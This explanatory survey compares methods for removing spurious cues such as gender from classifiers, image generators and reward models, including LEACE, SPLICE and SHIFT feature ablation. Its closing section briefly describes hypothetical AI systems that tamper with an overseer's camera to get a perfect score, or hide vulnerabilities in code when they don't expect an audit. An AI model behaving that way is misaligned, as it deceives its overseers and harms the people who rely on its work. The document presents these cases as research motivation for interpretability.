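The ambiguous set contains no conflicting examples, so only concept bottleneck probing, word deletion and SHIFT can work with it alone. Having to name the cue is a weakness when the data contain one that nobody has noticed. For example, balancing or erasing gender would not address a difference in nationality.

### Balanced and last-layer retraining

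Balanced retraining trains the classifier on data like the balanced set, where gender doesn't help predict profession. In general, how much gender helps depends on q, the share of conflicting examples in the training data. Suppose the two professions are equally common, the text makes gender obvious, and within each profession the rest of the text doesn't depend on gender. The odds that a woman in the data is a nurse are then (1 − q) to q, before considering the rest of her biography. The classifier with the lowest loss therefore adds log((1 − q)/q) to the logit for "nurse" for every woman and subtracts it for every man.

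If conflicting examples are rare, one can give them extra weight instead of collecting more. Giving the conflicting and agreeing examples equal total weight reduces gender's contribution to zero but makes the fit noisier. A standard measure of this added noise is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. For n examples, of which a fraction q conflict, it is 4q(1 − q)n.

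| Share of conflicting examples | Gender's contribution to the logit, unweighted | Effective sample size per 1,000 examples, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 0 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 40 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 360 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 640 |
| 50% | 0 | 1,000 |

With 1% conflicting examples, 1,000 biographies are worth about 40 balanced ones.

Last-layer retraining applies the same idea to the final linear layer only. It first trains the whole model on the biased data, then freezes everything below the last layer and refits that layer on a small balanced set. This takes fewer conflicting examples because there are far fewer parameters to fit. A probe on Pythia's activations, for example, has 512 weights and a constant. The method can work only if the frozen activations still represent the intended signal.

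In the profession experiment, the language model stays frozen and only the probe is trained, so the two kinds of retraining are the same. Marks and colleagues trained a probe on the balanced set as an oracle, which allows a direct comparison between balanced retraining and feature ablation on the same biographies, models and layers. SHIFT with retraining came close to the oracle on both models.

Marks and colleagues report a single oracle for each model, so their results don't show how many balanced examples it would take to match SHIFT. This matters in practice because labelling a hundred short biographies by gender and profession, at a few seconds each, is probably quicker than interpreting 67 features. SHIFT's advantage is clearest when examples that break the spurious correlation don't exist or nobody can tell which ones they are.

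### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation needs training data from at least two environments, but no description of the cue. Environments are data sources that share a task but differ in how reliably the cue predicts the label. The method looks for one classifier that is optimal in every environment. If the cue agrees with the label 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the best weight for the cue differs between them, so a classifier that uses it can't be optimal in both.

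Finding such a classifier exactly is too hard, so the usual version adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the function that computes the logits, and Rₑ is its average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies all the logits. If the derivative of Rₑ with respect to w isn't zero at w = 1, the classifier is too confident or not confident enough in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

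Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this method on the biographies. They formed ten pairs of professions, each with one mostly male and one mostly female. For each pair, they resampled the biographies into two training environments, one where the subject's gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies and one where it matched in 80%. They trained a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model. Professional vocabulary strongly predicts profession, so they flipped 25% of the training labels at random to make gender a competitive predictor.

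An idealised classifier shows how the penalty works in this setting. Suppose that it uses a single two-valued signal and gives a logit of size b in that signal's favour. The derivative in the penalty is then

b (σ(b) − pₑ)

where pₑ is the share of examples in environment e for which the signal agrees with the recorded label. It is zero when the classifier ignores the signal (b = 0) or when its confidence σ(b) equals pₑ. After the flips, gender agrees with the recorded label in 74.5% of the first environment and 65% of the second. A perfect reading of the profession agrees in 75% of both. In the table, b is the best single value for the two environments together, and λ is 1,000, the value that Grunenwald and colleagues used for the biographies.

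| Signal | Agreement, first environment | Agreement, second environment | Reduction in loss compared with guessing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.5% | 65% | 0.16 | 3.15 |
| Profession | 75% | 75% | 0.26 | 0 |

The penalty for using gender is about twenty times the benefit. In the ambiguous set, however, gender and profession both agree with the label in every example, so the penalty is the same for both signals no matter how someone divides the set into environments, and the method can't distinguish them.

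Grunenwald and colleagues tested on biographies in which every subject belonged to the profession's minority gender, so a classifier that relied on gender would always be wrong. Invariant risk minimisation raised average accuracy over the ten profession pairs from 43.35% to 78.78%, and it helped on every pair. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% on the five pairs with the most similar professions, and from 58.4% to 85.3% on the five least similar pairs, where vocabulary separates the professions more easily. On the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

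These figures can't be compared with SHIFT's because the test set resembles only the conflicting half of the balanced set, and the professions, language model and training data all differ.

Grunenwald and colleagues also used gender labels to create the two environments in this experiment, by resampling the biographies. In principle the environments could be existing sources, such as two websites, without gender labels. But earlier studies that they review found little benefit from natural environments, such as genres of text, and more from environments built to differ in a known bias. Their own tests with artificial cues support this, since accuracy tended to rise as the cue's strength differed more between environments.

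The method can also fail when the label is more common in one environment than in another, especially if the label causes the input. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, and it was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai than in those from the NIH. The best prediction for the same image therefore depends on the hospital, so no classifier can be optimal at both hospitals without knowing which one the image came from.

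Removing the cue can also lower accuracy. In a second test, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly in positive reviews and the other mostly in negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty of 10 gave slightly better overall accuracy than ordinary training but removed less of the reliance on names. For their tests with artificial cues, they chose λ by measuring accuracy on data with the cue reversed, which someone with only biased data can't do.

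Other methods infer which examples conflict. One trains an ordinary classifier, then trains again with extra weight on the training examples the first classifier got wrong. This requires no labels for the cue, but the training set must contain conflicting examples that the first classifier gets wrong. On the ambiguous set, a classifier that follows gender makes no mistakes, so there are no examples to reweight.

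### Nullspace projection and LEACE

Concept erasure starts from labels for the cue and edits the activations so that a classifier can no longer read the cue from them. Iterative nullspace projection does this in rounds. It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict gender, then removes the part of each activation that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

It trains a new gender classifier on the edited activations and repeats the process until the new classifier fails.

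The repetition is necessary because a classifier gives the most weight to the most reliable evidence. Suppose that two coordinates both equal G (−1 for men and +1 for women) plus independent noise, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best linear classifier weights them 4 to 1. Removing the direction given by these weights leaves a combination from which a new classifier can still identify gender about 65% of the time. A second round removes this combination too, which eliminates both coordinates and anything else they represented.

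LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids the rounds. It computes a single edit from the covariance between the activations and the attribute:

r(x) = μ + W⁺ U Uᵀ W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations x and the attribute z. The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling and rotating them so that every direction has variance one and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. W⁺ reverses the whitening. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space perpendicular to the columns of W Σ_xz. LEACE therefore whitens the activations, removes the part that varies with gender, and undoes the whitening.

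For an attribute with two values the formula becomes simpler. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of women and men, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which for this version must be invertible. Then

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference between the average activations for women and men. The multiple is proportional to a linear regression's prediction of gender from the activation. In the example with two noisy coordinates, LEACE removes one dimension, while nullspace projection removes two.

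After this edit, the covariance between the activations and gender is zero, which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* gives as the exact condition for linear classifiers to be unable to predict the attribute. Zero covariance with a two-valued attribute means that men and women have the same average activation, μ, so a linear classifier with weights w and bias c gives both groups the same average score, w·μ + c. The usual training losses are convex, so each group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at that score. No linear classifier can therefore have a lower loss than the best one that gives everyone the same score.

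This guarantee covers only the loss, so a fixed threshold can still sometimes do better than chance. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is 0 for every man, −1 for 90% of women, and 9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, and a logistic regression would learn to ignore the coordinate. But with equal numbers of men and women, classifying values below −0.5 as "woman" and the rest as "man" would be right 95% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear probes, and it holds exactly only for the data used to compute the covariances.

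### Erasing gender when it coincides with profession

In the ambiguous set, the gender and profession labels match on every example, so they have the same covariance with the activations. An edit that sets one covariance to zero also sets the other to zero. By LEACE's guarantee, no linear classifier trained on the edited set can then predict profession better than guessing.

The toy case of two signals shows what happens to the information. Let the activation be the pair (sP, tG), with P = −1 for professors and +1 for nurses, and G = −1 for men and +1 for women. On the ambiguous set the average activation differs between the two groups by (2s, 2t), so erasure removes this direction. What is left is a multiple of

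t·(sP) − s·(tG) = st(P − G)

| Biography | P − G |
|---|---|
| Male professor | 0 |
| Female nurse | 0 |
| Male nurse | 2 |
| Female professor | −2 |

The remaining coordinate is zero for everyone in the ambiguous set, so a probe trained there can't learn to use it, even though it would separate male nurses from female professors perfectly. Iterative nullspace projection fails in the same way, because a gender classifier trained on the ambiguous set is also a profession classifier.

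Supervised erasure therefore needs gender labels, but not profession labels, on data in which gender and profession aren't perfectly correlated. One could estimate the gender direction from the other 26 occupations in the biographies, apply the edit to the ambiguous set and then train the profession probe. Erasure would then need fewer labels than last-layer retraining, which needs both labels on conflicting examples, but more than SHIFT, which needs neither. However, the guarantee wouldn't carry over to nurses and professors, because the covariance may differ in the other occupations.

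The problem begins well before gender and profession coincide completely. Suppose both signals have equal size in the toy case and gender matches profession in a share p of the data. The second column of the table gives the share of the profession covariance that remains after simply removing the direction of the gender covariance, measured as a ratio of squared lengths, as in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

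| Gender matches profession | Profession covariance left after erasure | Greatest stretch under SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.0004 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | no solution |

A similar loss occurs in real activations. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to distinguish professors from people in other occupations based on their biographies. Gender matched the label in a chosen share of the biographies. When that share was 0.9, LEACE kept 0.07 of the profession covariance, while spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the gender direction without whitening first, kept 0.001.

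Those two figures exaggerate the difference between the methods. LEACE and SAL remove the same direction and differ only in how they transform the rest of the representation. The same paper proves that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either edit, because its weights can be as large as needed to amplify a weak signal. The surviving share matters when the classifier is refitted with a penalty on large weights, or not refitted at all.

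### What SPLICE adds

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proposes SPLICE to limit this damage. SPLICE looks for a matrix P that changes the activations as little as possible while meeting two conditions:

P Σ_xz = 0

P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

The first condition is the one LEACE uses, with z as the gender label. The second keeps the representation's covariance with the task label y unchanged, so SPLICE needs both gender and task labels.

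The BERT experiment refitted a regularised logistic regression after each edit. As the link between gender and profession in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL on a test set without that link. With very weak regularisation the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where gender is less closely tied to the label, the methods hardly differed after refitting. Accuracy was between 81.47% and 81.64% for all three methods and for the unedited representations. Without refitting, accuracy was 81.31% before any edit, 81.07% after LEACE, 81.11% after SPLICE and 78.35% after SAL.

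SPLICE has no solution when the association is perfect. On the ambiguous set, Σ_xz and Σ_xy are the same vector, so SPLICE's two conditions require P to send that vector to zero and also leave it unchanged, which no matrix can do. When the association is slightly weaker, a solution exists, but SPLICE has to separate two nearly parallel directions. When gender matches profession 99% of the time, it stretches some differences between activations almost fifty-fold (last column of the table above), along with any noise in those directions.

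The choice between these edits matters more inside a language model whose remaining layers stay frozen. The same paper applied them at the last layer of three Llama models and measured how strongly the odds of "he" over "she" depended on a profession's stereotyped gender, as for "plumber", and on its factual gender, as for "waitress". On Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE, 5.90 after SAL and 24.27 after SPLICE. SPLICE preserved the factual signal best, but made the model depend on it more than it originally had. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, SPLICE's performance fell as the edit covered more layers.

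### LEACE and feature ablation on the same data

Marks and colleagues didn't run LEACE, SPLICE or nullspace projection in the SHIFT experiment, and neither did Yin and colleagues when they extended it to Gemma-2-9B. The SPLICE experiments use BERT, divide the biographies differently and include no feature ablation. Ranking SHIFT against erasure using these separate results would mix the effect of the method with that of the data.

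A fair test would use the same ambiguous set, balanced set and layer as the original experiment. It would fit LEACE on separate samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 texts with gender labels, and for each sample size retrain the probe on the ambiguous set after LEACE has edited it. This would estimate how many gender labels LEACE needs to match SHIFT's inspection.

The two methods probably make different errors. LEACE shifts every activation along a single direction, so it also removes any other information that varies along that direction, such as the presence of words about care if they were more common in women's texts. Feature ablation is more selective because it changes an activation only on tokens where the rejected features are active, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what remains.

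### Concept bottleneck probing

Concept bottleneck probing gives the classifier only a text's similarity to task-related keywords. It is the alternative whose information requirements are closest to SHIFT's. Marks and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on models that combine images and text. Ten of their 20 keywords are about nursing, such as "nurse" and "hospital", and ten are about academic work, such as "professor" and "research".

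They turned each keyword into a concept vector by running it through the language model, taking the activation at its last token and subtracting the average over all 20 keywords. Without the subtraction the vectors were nearly parallel, because activations share a large common component. Each biography then becomes a list of 20 numbers, the cosine similarities between its averaged activation and the concept vectors:

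sᵢ(x) = z(x)·cᵢ / (‖z(x)‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

A logistic regression trained on the ambiguous set makes a prediction from these 20 numbers. This method doesn't require editing the language model, training a dictionary or inspecting features.

The table lists its scores next to SHIFT's, as percentages on the balanced set. The Pythia and Gemma-2-2B figures come from Marks and colleagues, and the Gemma-2-9B figures from Yin and colleagues.

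| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 90.3 |

SHIFT with retraining has the higher average accuracy on all three models, but its lead shrinks from 9.8 points on Pythia to 4.8 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. Its worst-group accuracy is 21.3 points higher on Pythia but 1.2 points lower on Gemma-2-9B. The 1.2-point difference could be noise, but that is still little benefit for the work of searching for features and inspecting 71 of them, when the alternative is a list of 20 words.

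Yin and colleagues got 90.1% and 86.8% with the keyword method on Gemma-2-2B, within 0.1 points of the original results. The ordinary probe's worst-group accuracy, however, varied widely between the two papers. A classifier with 20 inputs, all related to the task, can vary much less in how it classifies male nurses and female professors.

A classifier that uses only task words can still pick up gender. If the model's activation for "nurse" has a female component, a woman's biography will be slightly more similar to "nurse" whatever her job. This probably happened on Pythia, where the classifier correctly labeled 93.4% of the biographies in which gender and profession agree and 73.2% of those in which they conflict. On Gemma-2-2B the two figures were 90.3% and 90.1%. The larger model may separate the meaning of "nurse" from the gender of nurses more cleanly, or the keywords may suit Gemma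 better.

The method's success also depends on the list. Marks and colleagues report results for one list, written by people who knew which two professions they had to separate, so the effect of a worse list is unknown. They also compared performance to choose how to normalise the vectors, but don't state whether they measured it on the ambiguous or the balanced set. For SHIFT, they ruled out any tuning on the balanced set.

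Word deletion, which matched SHIFT with retraining at one of Pythia's layers but not at another, asks a person to list words for the cue instead of words for the task. A task list has the advantage when the cue is unknown, because the person only has to describe what the classifier should do. It has a disadvantage when the task is hard to put into words. Twenty keywords cover nursing and academic work fairly well, but nobody could list twenty words that identify pneumonia in an X-ray, and a list for "helpful answer" would miss most of what makes an answer helpful. SHIFT's inspector only has to recognise whether a given feature belongs to the task.

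## Reducing bias without removing knowledge of groups

The profession classifier can lose all information about gender because its only task does not depend on it. A model that writes text or makes images has many tasks, and some of them require knowledge of groups. If someone asks for a picture of a woman who works as a plumber, the model should show a woman, but it should not assume that a plumber is a man when the request leaves gender open. An edit to such a model needs one test of whether the model still recognises groups and another of whether it uses them where they should not count. A model that could not tell men from women would pass the second test. Some gender information must therefore remain in the activations, although this leakage would be a problem if the goal were to remove gender entirely.

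### Names and professions in Gemma-2-9B

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, measured both sides in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt lists eight words and asks the model to write a label after each one. There are five tasks:

- Two tasks ask for the race or gender that goes with a first name. The 400 names come with labels, so these tasks measure recognition.
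- Two ask for the race or gender that goes with an occupation such as "nurse" or "engineer". There is no right answer, and an unbiased model would spread its labels evenly.
- One asks for the level of education that goes with an occupation. Here the association is partly real, so the standard is data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

For the tasks with occupations, Shan and Mueller scored bias by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's labels P and the reference R:

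KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

The sum runs over the possible labels c. The score is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model's answers become more lopsided.

They chose features from ready-made dictionaries in two ways. Attribution ranks features by their effect on the probability of the model's answer, using integrated gradients as SHIFT does. Correlation ranks them by how closely their activation tracks a particular group label. From each ranking they took the top 100 features per layer and set them to zero at the word being labelled. They also tried zeroing only the features on both lists (the intersection), and only the attribution features that were not on the correlation list. Nobody judged the features for relevance, and there would have been too many to read.

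Shan and Mueller often selected features on one task and measured the effect on another. The table gives the main results for race and gender. Ideally, name accuracy stays high and profession bias falls.

| Features ablated | Name accuracy | Profession bias (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| **Race:** none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution, from names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Correlation, from names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
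| Intersection, from names | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Attribution, from professions | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation, from professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| **Gender:** none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution, from names | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Correlation, from names | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Attribution, from professions | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Correlation, from professions | 87.6% | 0.690 |

Choosing features by attribution worked better than choosing them by correlation for both race and gender. The best edit for race cut bias by 34.2% and lowered recognition by 2 points. For race, features chosen by correlation raised bias by 23.6% in one case and lowered recognition by almost 14 points in the other. For gender, the best attribution edit in the table cut bias by 6.1% and raised recognition slightly.

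The reduction in gender bias seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328, eight for each of 41 occupations. When all eight answers for an occupation name the same gender, its KL score in base-2 logarithms is 1, and changing one answer lowers the score by 0.54. Shan and Mueller report a fall of exactly 0.54 for "CEO" and "supervisor" and of 0.59 for "cook", which is what one changed answer in seven would give. Nearly all the other occupations stayed the same. Averaged over all 41 occupations, these three falls account for 0.041 of the total improvement of 0.042.

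The race result is more substantial but uneven. Bias fell steeply for "engineer", "sheriff" and "cashier" but rose for "janitor", "sewer" and "carpenter". On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, attribution cut gender bias by about 24% and race bias by less than 4%. That model recognised race from names only 61.8% of the time, so its race figures are less informative.

### What the ablated features do

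Among the highest-ranked features behind these labels, Shan and Mueller found ones active on dates and numbers, programming syntax and technical prose, rather than on race or gender. They interpret these features as signs of formality that the model has come to associate with competence, and so with particular groups.

The ablations may instead make answers look fairer by damaging the model. The prompts ask for a rigid list of words, hyphens and labels, and features for numbers and code may help the model produce such lists. Disturbing those features would make the answers less certain, and less certain answers look fairer because an even spread gets the best score. Attribution ablations raised perplexity, which uses another language model to measure how irregular the output is, by 30% on average and by 70.5% for features selected on gender and profession. But the best race edit raised perplexity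 by only 3.4%, so general damage can't easily explain that result. A control with random features would help to settle the question, but the four sets that Shan and Mueller compared don't include one.

The results also depended on the order of the list. When the prompt asked for the label before the word, every ablation of race features lowered recognition and increased bias. Gender bias still fell, but so did recognition. This makes it hard to say that the edits change the model's stereotypes in general.

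The best evidence of a wider effect comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a pronoun refers either to a worker or to someone else. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the occupation's majority gender. Ablating attribution features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. The published averages imply that accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82–83%, so the gain came almost entirely from sentences that contradict a stereotype. The choice of method hardly mattered, as all four sets of features reached between 78.3% and 79.6% on the 240 sentences.

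### Education and the collapse to "Bachelor"

The ranking of the two methods reversed when the features were selected on the education task. The table gives the KL score on all three occupation tasks after ablating those features.

| Features ablated | Education | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.692 | 0.686 | 0.910 |
| Attribution | 2.969 | 0.619 | 0.821 |
| Correlation | 1.172 | 0.656 | 0.937 |

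Ablating the features selected by attribution raised the education score by 75.5%, while ablating those selected by correlation lowered it by 30.7%. After the attribution ablation, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. The model had assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%, but after the ablation it always assigned them a bachelor's. Its answers for counsellors went from mostly master's degrees to 86% bachelor's and 14% high school.

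This happens because attribution doesn't distinguish legitimate influences on an answer from illegitimate ones. No influence on a guess about a cashier's race is legitimate, so weakening all of them moves the labels closer to the ideal. But if the question is about the cashier's education, weakening the influences also removes knowledge, and the model falls back on a common answer. In SHIFT, the inspector is supposed to prevent this.

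Correlation's success is also open to question because it mostly spread the answers out, which can improve a KL score even when the new answers are worse. For lawyers, the answers went from all doctoral-level degrees to 43% doctoral, 29% master's and 29% bachelor's, although an American lawyer normally needs a law degree. The KL score compares whole distributions, so individual answers also need to be checked for correctness.

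### Gender directions for image generators

Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, turns a written request into vectors with a text encoder from CLIP and draws the image from those vectors. Wu and colleagues edited the vectors and left the rest of the generator alone. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's activations for the *Bias in Bios* texts. For each profession P, they averaged the feature strengths over men's biographies and over women's, and took the difference Δ(P). When a request names that profession, they shift the vector z of the job word:

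z′ = z + γ Σᵢ Δᵢ(P) vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and γ is a small negative number. For a profession outside the 28 in the dataset, the method uses a weighted average of the stored differences. It requires labels for gender and profession.

The sparse autoencoder may contribute little here. Its decoder is linear, so the sum in the formula equals the difference between the average reconstructed activations of men and women in that profession. If the reconstructions are good, subtracting the averages of the original activations would give nearly the same vector without a dictionary. Wu and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones but not with this simple difference. The formula also moves every profession from the male average towards the female one, which would be the wrong direction for nurses.

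Their evaluation covers both recognition and biased use. For 83 professions they asked for "a man", "a woman" and "a person" who works in that job, and had another model, BLIP-2, judge the gender in each picture. Mismatch is the share of wrong genders when the request specifies one. Skew is the share of the majority gender among ten pictures for each neutral request, averaged over the professions. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent:

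| Method | Mismatch | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.84 | 85.18 |
| SAE gender directions | 0.06 | 83.49 |
| SFID (replaces single coordinates) | 0.66 | 84.58 |
| CLIP-clip (removes single coordinates) | 0.54 | 84.70 |
| Prompt Debias (projection) | 49.94 | 99.76 |

In the last row, Prompt Debias destroyed recognition, and nearly every request for a woman produced a man. The SAE edit left recognition intact but did little about the bias. The skew figures correspond to 707 and 693 pictures out of 830, and a difference of 14 could be chance. An ideal generator would score about 62 on this measure, not 50, because ten fair coin tosses rarely split evenly. The edit therefore closed about 7% of the gap to that score.

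On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the SAE edit reached a skew of 82.53 with 0.60% mismatches. Prompt Debias had a lower skew of 76.57, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that their method has the best skew on every model, but it had 11.39% mismatches. The SAE edit had its largest effect on SDXL, a bigger version, where it reduced skew by more than 6 points but also reduced image quality. The Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, fell from 13.79 to 10.25 on SDXL and stayed within 0.4 of its original value on the other three versions.

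### Rescaling features in CLIP

CLIP can also search a collection of photographs by comparing each image's vector with the vector of a written query. A search for "a photo of a criminal" may then return mostly men. *SEM* splits the query's vector into sparse features and multiplies each by its own factor, so it can shrink or boost a feature instead of only removing it. One variant uses captions that describe men and women to find the features tied to gender, then shrinks them and boosts those tied to the query. Another variant, which doesn't require knowing the bias, compares each feature's response to the query with its response to 328 captions about unrelated scenes, and shrinks the features that aren't specific to the query.

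The table covers searches of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using the smaller of two CLIP models. Gender skew is again a KL divergence, and precision measures how well the results match the requested hair colour.

| Method | Gender skew, stereotype queries | Gender skew, hair colour | Precision, hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.314 | 0.179 | 0.629 |
| Projecting out a gender subspace | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.659 |
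| *SEM*, bias not named | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.678 |
| *SEM*, bias named | 0.240 | 0.172 | 0.728 |
| PRISM (learned projection) | 0.143 | 0.060 | 0.669 |

*SEM* raised precision by more than any other method in the table, but it reduced bias less than PRISM, which learns its projection from captions in which the class and the bias vary independently. The results depend on the data, however. With an older CLIP model and FairFace, another set of portraits, the variant that doesn't name the bias cut gender skew for stereotype queries from 0.170 to 0.031, while projection cut it only to 0.111.

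The boost was needed to preserve the query's meaning. With the smaller CLIP, the variant with a named bias reached 43.3% worst-group accuracy on the birds pasted onto land or water, but 8.1% when it only shrank features. Sparse features helped less consistently. When *SEM* applied the variant without a named bias directly to CLIP's ordinary coordinates instead, worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 49.8% to 56.3% with the smaller model but fell from 52.3% to 40.0% with the larger one.

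Debiasing methods that depend on naming the bias can reduce worst-group accuracy. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested several CLIP methods on UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious cues. A linear classifier on unedited CLIP vectors had 38.7% worst-group accuracy. After PRISM, it had 3.2% when a language model guessed the biases and 17.7% when the two true cues were supplied. The directions for the two cues overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other, and Mertia and colleagues think that suppressing several directions also removes information about the class. They list only one earlier method of this kind, a variant of *SEM*, that doesn't need someone to specify the cue.

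### Formatting, length and flattery in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to get higher scores. If the reward model favours long, neatly formatted or flattering answers, the language model learns to produce them. The distinction between having knowledge and using it in a biased way applies here too. A reward model has to detect formatting to judge a response to a request for a table, but formatting shouldn't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

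In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ablated formatting features in six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting (bold text, headings and lists) and a plain copy of each. They looked for features consistently stronger in the formatted version and set the top ten to zero. The dictionaries came from the original Llama model and reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, so they searched only those layers. Unlike SHIFT, the method passes on the edited reconstruction without adding back the SAE error term.

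The test, RM-Bench, asks the reward model to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. In the easy part the correct response has the better formatting, in the hard part the incorrect one does, and in the normal part they match. These are averages over the six models, in percent:

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten formatting features ablated | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
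| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Ablation raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard part and lowered it by 5.1 points on the easy part, where relying on formatting had helped the models. A reward model that ignored formatting would do equally well on both parts. The accuracy gap between them shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so more than two thirds of the bias remained.

Sun and colleagues use the comparison in the last row to argue that debiasing requires sparse features. They subtracted the full average difference between formatted and plain activations in every edited layer, and accuracy fell to near chance. In two models the preference for formatting reversed, which suggests that the subtraction was too strong. A weaker subtraction, or a projection such as LEACE, would have been a fairer baseline.

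Formatting features that are spurious in one model can be useful in another. In the Tulu reward model, ablating features that had been selected on a different reward model raised the hard score from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut the easy score from 91.9% to 54.2% and overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%. Sun and colleagues also ran a small test of politeness, the closest they came to testing flattery. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablation raised it to 66.0%.

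*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of attributes such as length and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) on a reward model's scores. It uses rewritten responses as supervision to train a sparse encoder in which one feature tracks length, another confidence, another sycophancy, and so on. The method uses each feature to find the direction in the activations that varies with its attribute, then reduces the weight that the reward model's final linear layer gives to that direction, much as LEACE would. It doesn't ablate the features themselves. For a new dataset, it picks the attributes that influence the scores most, without using data on which responses people preferred.

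Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. The better of two retraining methods gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. When Liu and colleagues edited a single attribute along the feature's own dictionary direction, the gains were only about half a point, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points when they used the direction estimated from the data. The sparse feature was useful mainly for detecting the attribute.

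They also trained language models on the edited scores. Qwen3-4B wrote 274 words per answer before this training, 331 after training on the original reward model and 285 after training on the edited one. A separate language model rated these three sets of answers 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04 for sycophancy, and 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10 for quality. The edit also reduced verbosity and sycophancy in a second language model, where it barely changed quality.

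Correcting for length can remove something people want, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier results in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. It also warns that when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, suppressing one can shift training pressure to the others, and it names sycophancy and confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. After an edit reduces length bias, the language model trained with the edited reward model therefore also needs to be tested for sycophancy.

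## Ablation as a model for removing unwanted reasoning

People can test a reward model for flattery by writing a flattering wrong answer and a plain correct one and comparing the scores. Marks developed SHIFT for cases where nobody can write such a pair because nobody can tell the good outputs from the bad ones. In the profession experiment, gender stands for a bad reason behind a good-looking answer, and ablating the gender features stands for removing that reason. In 2024 Marks called the experiment the strongest demonstration so far that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, could help reduce existential risk.

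### Behaviourally identical classifiers

Developers usually train a model to score highly on some measure, often one close to the approval of human evaluators. Marks gave two examples of models that could score well and still behave badly. In one, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the overseer checks its work through the vault's camera. The system can get a perfect score by tampering with the camera. In the other, a model writes secure code when it expects a close audit and hides vulnerabilities in its code when it doesn't.

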